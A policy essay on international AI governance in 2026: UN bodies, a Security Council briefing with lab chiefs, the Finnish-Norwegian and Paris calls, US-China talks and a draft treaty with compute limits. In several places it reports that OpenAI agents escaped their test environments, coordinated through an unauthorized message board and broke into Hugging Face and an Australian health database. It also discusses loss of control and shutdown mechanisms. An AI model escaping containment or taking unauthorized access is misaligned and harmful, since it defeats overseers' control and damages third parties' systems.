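The Panel has already worked quickly once. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents escaped from their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorized message board and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the Panel published an account of the incident about two months later, as the Assembly's yearly session opened. The experts could publish without asking any government, while diplomats had needed longer than that to agree on the Panel's terms.

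### Company leaders before the Security Council

The Security Council discussed the same incident on 23 September 2026, two days after a separate leaders' call on AI. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) lists formal Council meetings on AI in July 2023 and December 2024, and South Korea chaired another in September 2025. The 2026 meeting was the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of control. France, which held the Council's presidency that month, invited Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN Panel, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face.

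Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, quotes Bengio as calling the dangers "real and imminent". Bengio said the agents had done things that would be crimes if a person did them, and he rejected the companies' argument that competition forces them to keep going. He called for frontier AI to be licensed. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he also wanted a common definition of an AI incident, a shared reporting system, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.

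Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring what models can do and how risky they are. He also wanted a fast system for reporting incidents and secure channels through which governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure could warn one another. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made three proposals:

- narrow agreements that every country can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons
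- ways for states to assess frontier models and verify that others keep their commitments
- common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, with notification of incidents that matter for global security

Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, whose company had been the victim in July, wanted companies to share full records of what their agents do. All four speakers asked for more openness about incidents. Most of these requests were modest, because the G7 code already asks developers to report incidents and the safety institutes are working on common tests. A UN agreement could extend these measures to China and Russia. Licensing would be a much bigger step, since few governments can legally refuse permission to build or release a model.

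Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected the idea that worries about control were a reason to pause AI or constrain it with a new global structure, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He also told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Russia's deputy ambassador wanted states to set controls nationally and to hold any international dialogue among governments and by consensus, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026).

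China was friendlier toward the UN. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for shared governance and public oversight of technology companies, and warned against major powers seeking "digital hegemony" and forcing others to take sides. He wanted every country to be free to choose its own technology and urged more use of open-source models, where Chinese companies are strong. He asked for wide participation and cheap access more than for limits on developers.

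France had organized a briefing, so members had no draft resolution to vote on. A draft with binding limits would almost certainly have failed, because the United States and Russia can each veto one. Members struggle to agree even on a statement. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* describes a joint statement on AI and international security that Slovenia had issued on 31 December 2025 with the support of France, Denmark and Greece. The other eleven members did not join.

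Even if the United States changed its mind, that might not be enough either. Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. If that is right, China risks little by supporting global governance in general terms while the United States is blocking it, and the text of an actual agreement would show how far China's support goes.

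### Trading scope for coverage

Amodei's proposal for narrow agreements gives up scope to gain coverage. Underdal's law still applies, but the least enthusiastic state differs from one subject to another. A government that refuses any limit on how its companies train models may be willing to forbid terrorists from using one to make a virus, because its own people could be among the victims. Wide coverage is also especially valuable here because the misuse of open-weight models is close to a weakest-link risk.

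The Security Council has passed a similar rule before. In September 2003 President George W. Bush asked it to act against the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and seven months later it unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which obliged every UN member to prohibit terrorists and other non-state groups from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. No state had to ratify the resolution, and none could opt out. Because only fifteen governments had to vote, the Council achieved universal coverage faster than any of the treaties discussed earlier. More than twenty years later, however, many governments have still not passed all the laws the resolution requires.

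A narrow ban is easy to agree on, but it lacks depth. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids nearly every state to develop such weapons by any method, and Resolution 1540 covers terrorists. A simple ban on doing the same thing with AI would add little beyond publicity. It would add more if governments had to make developers test their models for this ability and block dangerous requests. But that would be harder to agree on, because China would face rules on the open models it promotes, and the United States would face the kind of global governance that Kratsios rejected.

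Most of the ban's effectiveness would depend on Amodei's other two proposals, on verification and common tests, which are both harder to negotiate. Governments might sensibly agree on the ban first and then use it to justify the tests, but they could then sign the ban, announce a success and stop there.

Another candidate for a narrow agreement came from the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, who told the Council on 24 November 2026 that only humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Such a rule would be simple to write, but states would find it very difficult to check whether others were following it.

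### Thirteen years on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in November 2013 to discuss such weapons, nine years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They began with informal meetings, followed by a formal expert group in 2017. In 2019 the members endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons. Many governments wanted to start negotiating a treaty at the convention's review conference in December 2021, but Russia, India and the United States were among those that refused. In 2023 the members asked the experts to work out the elements of a possible agreement by 2026, without deciding whether it would be binding.

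The next review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, decided to start drafting international rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that the experts have two years to produce a text and that governments left its legal status open. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

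The most reluctant party does not always set the terms. The conference's members got a deadline three years shorter than the American proposal's and kept the possibility of a treaty. Reluctant governments gave way on the deadline because they lost little by doing so. They kept their veto over the result, since the convention's members will also have to adopt the finished text by consensus. If the experts finish on schedule, governments will have a draft in late 2028, fifteen years after they took up the subject. A binding text would then also need ratifications. The landmine campaigners, by contrast, had a finished treaty eleven months after Canada took the issue out of the same forum.

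Armies moved ahead with AI without waiting for a diplomatic agreement. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy of Ukraine told the General Assembly in September 2026 that it was already a real possibility that AI would begin to decide what happens on the battlefield. Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by 2026 and repeated that goal to the Security Council in 2025, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he was still asking governments to start negotiating one three days after the Geneva conference ended.

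The General Assembly, which can vote, has moved faster on the same subject. In December 2023 it asked the Secretary-General for a report on autonomous weapons, by 152 votes to four with eleven abstentions. A year later it approved consultations in New York, open to all UN members, by 166 votes to three with fifteen abstentions. Russia voted against both resolutions and the United States supported them. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee passed another resolution by 156 votes to five, with the United States joining Russia in voting against it.

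These resolutions only make recommendations. A majority could go further and call a conference to write a treaty, as the Assembly did in 2016 for the nuclear weapons ban. The supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons would probably have a text within a year or two that way. The United States and Russia would almost certainly stay out, and China, which abstained in all three votes, might too.

Such a treaty would also put less pressure on outsiders than the landmine ban did, because campaigners would find it harder to document violations. A drone that chose its own target leaves much the same wreckage as one a pilot steered, so an army could deny using autonomous weapons and few people could prove otherwise. This is a good reason to keep the military powers in the talks, but a weaker reason to give each of them a veto over every step, because a treaty among willing states could at least stop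 its members from buying or exporting the weapons while the wider talks continued.

### Who gets a voice, and at what cost in time

Defenders of the UN route first cite its legitimacy. Guterres argues that the Dialogue gives every country a voice in governing AI and the Panel gives them all the same evidence. Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN reaches AI consensus* praises the arrangement for tying political talks to independent science. In the debate on the Panel's members, Uruguay, speaking for China and the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, called for international frameworks that include developing countries fairly. Interest in AI has also spread. In the Assembly's main debate in 2026, 128 of the 194 speeches mentioned it, while only five delegations had raised it four years earlier.

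Liberia argued the case of states without AI companies at the Security Council in September. Its ambassador, Lewis Brown, said the Council should not wait for a collapse before organizing a defense, and that technology affecting war and sovereignty was "squarely within the purview of the Council". The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that he also warned against both too much regulation and too little. Liberia had no part in building AI systems, but an attacker could use one against its banks or hospitals as easily as against those of a rich country.

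There is also a practical argument for including such states. Once dangerous abilities reach freely available models, enforcing rules about their use will require police and courts almost everywhere. A government that helped write the rules has more reason to enforce them. It may also be less receptive to the claim that AI safety is a way for rich countries to keep the technology to themselves.

But giving every country a voice does not guarantee more attention to safety. Chatham House observes that many countries of the Global South care more about getting computing power, data and infrastructure than about regulation. China urged the Panel to treat help with building countries' AI capacity as a "core issue". Poorer states have good reasons for these priorities, but the priorities draw attention away from frontier risks, much as the broad agenda did in New Delhi.

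Critics also say the UN cannot keep pace with AI. The Stimson Center says delegates follow procedures from the age of telegrams while AI changes "at the speed of algorithms". Chatham House says the UN lacks the technical capacity and speed to follow the technology, and that spending cuts are making this worse. It adds that the UN generally cannot override its members, and warns that consensus pushes negotiators toward the lowest common denominator, a criticism others had already made of the Global Digital Compact.

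The record supports this criticism for binding rules, where thirteen years of weapons talks have produced only a decision to start drafting. The criticism is much less convincing for scientific advice, since the Assembly appointed the Panel over American objections and the Panel reported on a serious incident within weeks. The need for consent from powerful governments slows the UN down, and smaller forums that include those governments have the same problem. The G7, with only seven members, has not agreed on a threshold for dangerous AI either.

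Chatham House expects substantial AI governance to emerge only after a crisis that makes inaction clearly worse than cooperation. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face and, in a separate case, an Australian government health database. Within months the Security Council held its most pointed discussion of AI so far, but it adopted nothing. The incidents caused no deaths or large economic losses, and they were evidently not enough to change the American position.

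Some governments hope to use a smaller forum that still includes the main powers. British foreign secretary Ed Miliband told the Council that Britain would put the control of AI at the center of its G20 presidency in 2027 and seek a single set of global standards. The G20 includes the United States, China, Russia and India, but it also works by consensus. At the UN, the Assembly can vote in its next session on whether to keep the Panel and the Dialogue going. The "common understandings" due in 2027 will be harder to reach, because they will mean little unless the United States accepts them.

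## The two leaders' calls of autumn 2026

In autumn 2026 two groups of leaders acted without waiting for the United States or China. Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September, and the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed seven weeks later. The September leaders mostly made demands of others, while the governments and companies in Paris made softer promises of their own.

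### A call written in days

In the second week of September, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger wrote publicly that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI had also voiced alarm about the pace of development. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reports that by 16 September Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, was consulting foreign colleagues about a political response. He said governments would have stepped in if three arms manufacturers had admitted they were losing control of their products. Norway could step in at a Norwegian arms factory but not at a laboratory in California.

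Støre and President Alexander Stubb of Finland published their text five days later. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists three demands:

1. Companies should write transparent safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, and should give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organizations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
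3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds.

None of the leaders promised to pass a law. The demand for "mandatory" testing is addressed to companies, and a company can make testing mandatory only for itself. Governments would have to legislate to make testing a legal requirement, as the EU has done for the most capable models sold there. The third demand needs the cooperation of other UN members. António Guterres welcomed the call, according to the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm (2026), but two days after the launch the American delegate told the Security Council that he opposed any drift toward global governance.

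When the broadcaster NRK asked Norway's digitalization minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what an appeal would change, he didn't claim much for it. He said governments had little choice but to use every diplomatic tool they had, because a few companies in a few countries control the research frontier (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026, *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*). That is a fair defense of a first step. The call put safety on the agenda of the UN's busiest week, and the drafters in Paris later cited it as groundwork.

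### What the Paris signatories promised

President Macron's meeting on 9 November included the companies. The text published by Government.nl has three main commitments. The first is a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, which would focus on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. If they name the models, readers will learn more than they can from the safety institutes' joint tests, whose reports do not show which model produced which score.

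In the second commitment, on responsibility, the signatories promised strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". How much this requires depends on the authority, and where none has set or recognized a standard, there is nothing to comply with. Governments also recognized that their laws should settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.

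Under the third commitment, governments and companies would share early warnings and information about serious cyberattacks and failures of control. They agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help", not to build one. Governments did promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. An office in Ottawa or Paris could take a tip from an engineer in San Francisco, but it could do little if the engineer's American employer retaliated.

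Developers separately promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to install mechanisms for shutting models down, "including during training and internal use". The shutdown promise is probably the deepest part of the text. Unlike most of the EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, it covers models that are never released. It applies only to operations within the developer's control, so it does not cover copies of open-weight models that other people have downloaded. Developers only acknowledged the risk of abliteration, a technique for removing a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

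The promise on outside testing is much weaker than the September demand. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in keeping with existing practices. A company that already admits evaluators can carry on as before, and one that doesn't can argue that testing would be inappropriate. These qualifications protect the companies, though it is not clear who asked for them. The leaders could demand mandatory testing in September because no company had to agree. In Paris the companies were parties to the text, so Underdal's law applied to them much as it does to states.

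The signatories created no new office or budget and plan to build on existing work, including the G7's Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments and the network of safety institutes. This spares them the kind of negotiation that took UN delegates eleven months for two advisory bodies. But the United States belongs to both the G7 and the network, and both usually need broad agreement to issue common guidance. A coalition that went ahead without Washington could therefore still have to wait for its agreement when carrying out the text. It could avoid this by relying on its own members' institutes, especially Britain's.

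### Who joined, and when

The Finnish-Norwegian call began with 22 leaders from 20 countries, according to the Finnish president's press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (Tasavallan presidentti, 2026). The 22 include Finland's president and prime minister, Ursula von der Leyen as president of the European Commission, and the leaders of Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries besides the Commission. Another government may have joined by then, or the count may include Finland twice.

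France was not a founding signatory. It is missing from the official launch list, and Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported on 23 September that it had not signed "for now". The article warned against reading this as opposition and noted that the French minister for AI had not commented. Some later lists include France. The call stayed open to new leaders, so these lists could also be correct if France signed after the launch. France may have been saving its effort for its own meeting, though that is a guess.

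The Paris list changed faster. On 9 November the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups, and said the list was still open. Press reports the next day repeated the count of six and ten. The latest official list, which the Dutch government published on 10 November, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, making nine governments. It drops the Tokyo developer Sakana AI, leaving nine companies, and does not mention the civil society groups.

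Sources conflict on whether Japan signed. *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, took part in the meeting and asked for closer international cooperation. Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationalen Regeln aber nicht zu*, wrote on 11 November that she had not signed. The Dutch list is better evidence than Ziegler's article, because it comes from a signatory government and the article may be based on the first list.

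The Canadian version lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent priorities, while the Dutch version and the French one on the Élysée site add verification. Either France made a late change or Canada posted an earlier draft. The addition matters less than it might, because the word appears only in that sentence and none of the three commitments includes a method of verification.

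| | Call for Control | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 21 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 |
| Time to an agreed text | Days after Støre began consulting colleagues | Finished within seven weeks of the September call, which it cites |
| Governments | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | 9 countries |
| Companies | None | 9 |
| Notable models of 2025 from signatory countries | 1 of 89 | 3 of 89 |
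| Deadline for carrying it out | None | None |

Both groups wrote their texts quickly. It is too early to measure how quickly the texts will be put into practice, but the lack of deadlines is a bad sign, since the Seoul deadline seems to have spurred several companies to publish their frameworks.

The evidence on growth is mixed. Three governments joined the Paris Call overnight, and the November list included four countries that were not on the September one, among them Britain, France and Japan, bringing the total across both lists to 24. But only five of the twenty September countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) signed in Paris. Germany and Spain were among the fifteen that did not. Many absences may reflect who attended Macron's meeting.

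The ozone protocol grew because countries outside it lost trade and poorer members received money. Neither of the autumn calls gives governments much reason to join or penalizes them much for staying out. New signatures are therefore likely to come from governments that already agree, and will add little coverage unless the United States or China signs.

### What a company's signature adds

With OpenAI and Anthropic as signatories, the Paris Call comes much closer to the frontier of AI development than it would with the nine governments alone. Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did any Chinese company, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. Google had signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU's code of practice, so it evidently does not object to voluntary safety promises in principle.

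A company can promise things that a foreign government cannot order. None of the nine governments could require OpenAI to install a shutdown mechanism for a model it uses only inside its American offices. A public promise also gives employees, customers and lawmakers something to hold the company to. California legislators later made part of the Seoul promise compulsory, and the same could happen to the shutdown promise.

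A company's home government can still overrule it, as the US government did with its June order against Anthropic. If American officials decided that test results on a model's hacking skills were too sensitive to share, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to withhold them from the Canadian and French governments, whatever they had signed. Information sharing among the Paris signatories therefore depends on the US government allowing it, at least for the most dangerous capabilities, which other governments most need to know about.

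Competition is the other weakness. Google, Meta and the Chinese developers are outside the agreement, so any signatory whose safety framework lets it match a rival's lower safeguards could use them as an excuse to weaken its own. This matters more for preventing loss of control than for sharing test methods and incident reports.

Some of the company signatures add little. Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had already made promises in Seoul, though Mistral was slow to keep its own. The other four, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Hugging Face and Synthesia, are new to such commitments but do not compete at the frontier. Hugging Face could still make a difference because it hosts many of the open-weight models that others modify.

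### No shared limit on risk

The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris text is too weak, and Stanciuc reports that it contains no shared risk limits. The text defines neither a capability too dangerous to release nor a test result that should stop a company from continuing. The September call went further, since its signatories at least wanted states to meet when models cross a threshold.

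Macron's summary of the meeting was more positive. He wrote that he had obtained commitments from everyone on independent evaluation, incident alerts and the responsibility of developers. "Everyone" overstated the agreement, since the US Treasury Secretary had taken part but his government did not sign. These commitments would not resolve CeSIA's objection either, because a company could test a model honestly, publish the results, warn other governments and still release the model.

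The best defense of the text is that common tests have to come before common limits. A limit helps little if two competent teams can give the same model very different scores, as the American and British institutes did in the network's pilot. Limits set by nine governments also would not bind the American companies. But two and a half years after the Seoul ministers planned their risk thresholds, governments were still promising to work on the framework that would come first.

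Three of the nine companies' frameworks already included conditions for halting a model's development and deployment. As a more modest option, the Paris governments could have asked the other six to write such conditions too, and all nine not to weaken theirs without public notice. This would not have set a shared limit, but it would have made the existing limits harder to abandon.

Not all French safety specialists sided with CeSIA. According to the Canadian list, the nonprofit SaferAI and the think tank Ifri signed, as did Yoshua Bengio's organization LawZero. They may have thought a weak text that included OpenAI and Anthropic was a better start than a strong one without them.

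### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain has the clearest plan for a follow-up. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had already said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reports that after the Paris meeting Britain wanted to take international AI standards to the G20.

Eight of the G20's nineteen member countries are on one of the two autumn lists: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. The European Commission, which represents the EU in the G20, signed in September. The other eleven countries include the United States, China and India, so a G20 agreement would cover nearly all frontier development. It would also need the consent of all three, and Britain could end up with another text like the New Delhi declaration.

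Britain's chances are better if the Paris signatories use the intervening months to build something, such as a working format for publishing test results or an agreed way to classify incidents. A reluctant government would accept either more easily than a new principle, and the signatories could keep using it if the G20 refused. The British presidency also gives them a deadline, which the Paris Call lacks.

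## Talks between the United States and China

Britain hopes to bring the United States and China into an AI agreement through the G20 in 2027, but the two governments are already talking directly. They are the smallest group that could cover nearly all frontier development. By early December 2026 they had announced a dialogue, an incident channel and a few spoken understandings, none of them binding.

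### From San Francisco to Washington

President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met near San Francisco in November 2023 and agreed that their governments should discuss AI. The Carnegie Endowment noted that the official American summary of the meeting stressed the risks of advanced AI, while the Chinese one was vaguer. Officials met in Geneva six months later. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American controls on chip exports. Foreign ministry officials responsible for North America led the Chinese side, in place of the agencies that usually negotiate technical AI questions.

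Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep control of any decision to fire nuclear weapons. The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026) reports that little cooperation followed. President Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, and a Chinese spokesman confirmed the agreement on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

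The two leaders met again in Washington on 24 September. The White House published the results in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its three-sentence passage on AI. The governments established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, planned the next exchange "by November 2026" and agreed to set up a channel for incidents.

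Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. Researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) used "artificial intelligence" when it reported the same results.

The two governments also gave different accounts of the leaders' views. *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), the readout from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent misuse of AI together and keep it under human control. It also reports that Trump called for more cooperation because AI "concerns the future of humanity". Stan (2026) quotes the readout's passages on AI in *‘Always under human control’*. Hours before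 the meeting, Trump had posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that the US Department of Justice was a sufficient guardrail. If both accounts are accurate, Trump supported talking about AI but opposed doing much about it.

Neither government has explained what counts as an incident. Bessent had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). It is also unclear what notice each side would give the other, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Nobody can therefore tell whether the escape of OpenAI's agents in July would have obliged Washington to call Beijing. Such incidents are hard to report because a government that discloses its own company's failure also reveals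 what the company's systems can do.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for the third time in 2026 on 19 November, beside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Afterward Trump told NBC that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He also said that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day he said he would not allow strong regulation that tried to control or suppress AI. Xi again called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

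Bessent gave a more specific account the next day. He told CNBC that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and later in the interview that no "major military operation" should start without a human, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The first version would forbid drones to choose their own targets, which the United States has declined to ban in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, while the second would forbid something that no government is known to want. Either would go beyond the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons, but neither includes a way to check compliance.

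Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover data centers in other countries where Chinese companies rent computing power. Nvidia's second-tier chip, the H200, remained the best one China could buy under license. Xi went ahead with the meeting, so the talks can evidently continue despite some hostile measures. But CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who expect the chip rules, an unfinished tariff deal and political change in Washington to strain relations.

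It is doubtful whether the dialogue has met. The Korea Times understood the exchange promised "by November" to be the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi discussed AI. However, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) described a separate AI dialogue scheduled for that month. By early December, there was no public sign that officials had held this dialogue or that the incident channel was working. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

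### Are two governments faster than twenty?

The United States and China took just over four months, from May to September 2026, to agree on one forum and one channel. That was faster than the UN, where delegates from 193 governments took eleven months to settle the terms of two advisory bodies. It was slower than the twenty countries behind the Finnish-Norwegian call, which agreed on a text within days, and the nine governments in the Paris Call, which did so within seven weeks. Counted from the 2023 summit near San Francisco, the agreement between the United States and China took almost three years.

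Talks between only the United States and China save the time needed to consult other governments, but they do not make either country more willing to make a deal. The twenty countries mostly asked others to act, which is easy to agree on. The United States and China would have to restrain their own companies, and each wants to know first what the other will do. When leaders want a deal, a small group can reach one quickly, as in the ten-day Moscow talks on the Partial Test Ban Treaty.

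### A draft treaty led by the pair

The most detailed proposal for a binding agreement between the United States and China comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit whose leaders expect superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would stop progress toward superintelligence, perhaps for decades, until developers could build it safely. People could keep using existing AI.

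An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It could later admit other states that have great power or particular leverage over AI development. Scher and colleagues keep the Council small because an agreement is easier to change when few parties have to consent. Speed matters because better algorithms make a training run of a given size more productive every year, so the limits on training would soon need revising. Any country could join the treaty, and nearly all should, but only Council members would decide on its terms. The Montreal Protocol gives a similar power to two-thirds of its parties.

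The draft depends on other countries joining because a pause by the United States and China alone would not be enough for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused without global enforcement, a developer elsewhere would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They expect most governments to follow the two leading powers, especially if members receive security benefits and access to computing power for permitted uses. For those that refuse, the draft provides for sanctions, visa bans and limits on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. As a last resort, the coalition would disrupt a project that came close to superintelligence.

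The treaty would limit training runs by the number of calculations they use:

- Above 10²⁴ calculations, training would be illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need approval and would have to accept monitoring.
- Below 10²², there would be no restrictions.

The ban starts at a tenth of the training compute at which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. It would have stopped the training of DeepSeek-R1, which used about four times the limit, and of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B, which used about five times the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system.

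To check compliance, member governments would first find existing chips, using sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence, electricity use and short-notice inspections. They would track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because few companies make them. Nobody could keep more computing power outside a monitored site than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors at monitored sites would check whether the chips were training new models or only running existing ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later replace some inspections. The United States and China could also gather evidence independently, so neither would have to trust a common inspectorate.

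An H100 performs at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second in the low-precision arithmetic common in training, and might average half that. At that average, a cluster at the 16-chip limit would do roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ a second. It would need about two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴ calculations, so one small hidden cluster is little threat to the ban. But it would reach 10²², the level that requires approval, in about a week. Ten hidden clusters that shared the work efficiently could pass the banned level in about ten weeks, which is why the treaty relies so heavily on finding the chips.

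The treaty would also prohibit some AI research, because better algorithms could produce more capable systems without more computing power. Governments would enforce this ban through interviews and whistleblowers. Research would be harder to police than data centers, because a few people with a new training method leave less evidence. The biological weapons talks failed over a similar difficulty.

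Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty. They also accept that it would mean giving up useful technology and the American lead in AI, impose costs on industry, risk leaks of secrets through inspections and create some opportunities for authoritarian rule. They would accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. A government that puts the chance much lower would see little reason to sign.

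### Each is the other's reluctant party

A treaty between two parties needs the agreement of both, so it moves at the pace of the less willing one, which differs by subject. The United States is more reluctant about rules, while China is probably at least as reluctant as the United States about inspection, if Chatham House is right about China's need for secrecy. On chips, the United States wants to keep a restriction that China wants removed. A deal could in principle trade concessions on some of these subjects, as when the ozone negotiators offered money for membership, but governments seldom trade away what they consider necessary for their security.

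Rivalry makes this harder. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI for global competition. Dario Amodei of Anthropic announced a precautionary slowdown in September, but warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Bessent argued in November that the American lead was the best defense against Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He insisted that the understanding on military decisions had nothing to do with competition. His claim is plausible for nuclear launches, where an accident would hurt both countries, but less plausible for faster weapons that might win a battle. Even the stable two-state agreement in Barrett's models would need inspections, which neither government has accepted.

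Other governments would have no vote on the rules that bound them. Britain, home to Google DeepMind, and the Netherlands, whose company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, could reasonably ask for seats on the Council. Taiwan, home of the chipmaker TSMC, has an even better claim, but Beijing regards the island as Chinese territory and would surely refuse. China objects to major powers forcing other countries to take sides, and a treaty run by two of them might well do that. France and China stayed out of the nuclear test ban that three powers wrote in 1963. Meanwhile, Washington is building Pax Silica, a partnership on AI supply chains, without Beijing.

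Supporters can reply that the excluded states would be worse off without any agreement, and that giving every state a vote could delay the treaty until it was useless. The argument about delay is persuasive for a short emergency pause, but much weaker for a regime meant to last decades, which would need help from police and customs officers in countries that had never agreed to its terms.

### Will the incentives ever align?

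In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, the policy writer Anton Leicht doubts that any preventive treaty is possible, meaning one made before powerful AI arrives rather than in response to it. He thinks work on such agreements is mostly wasted. He points out that the naval arms race after the First World War paused in 1922, when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need of more ships, and that no argument had stopped it.

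Leicht's case has three parts. First, the United States wants little from other countries on AI, because it could regulate its own companies at home, and neither it nor China will accept the loss of secrecy that inspection requires. Second, governments disagree about how important AI will be, so they will not make comparable concessions. Third, they keep changing their minds. A negotiation that begins with deepfakes and copyright may end up covering weapons, and the ministers who take over will distrust what junior officials agreed. Leicht's example is the EU AI Act, which nearly failed when foundation models became politically important.

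The events of 2026 support much of Leicht's argument. Washington chose bilateral deals over treaties, as he expected, and the September agreement followed a summer of incidents and many warnings from the laboratories. But the United States now does want something from China, because Bessent complains of cyberattacks carried out with Chinese models, and American law cannot reach the models' developers. That leaves more room for a bargain than Leicht allows.

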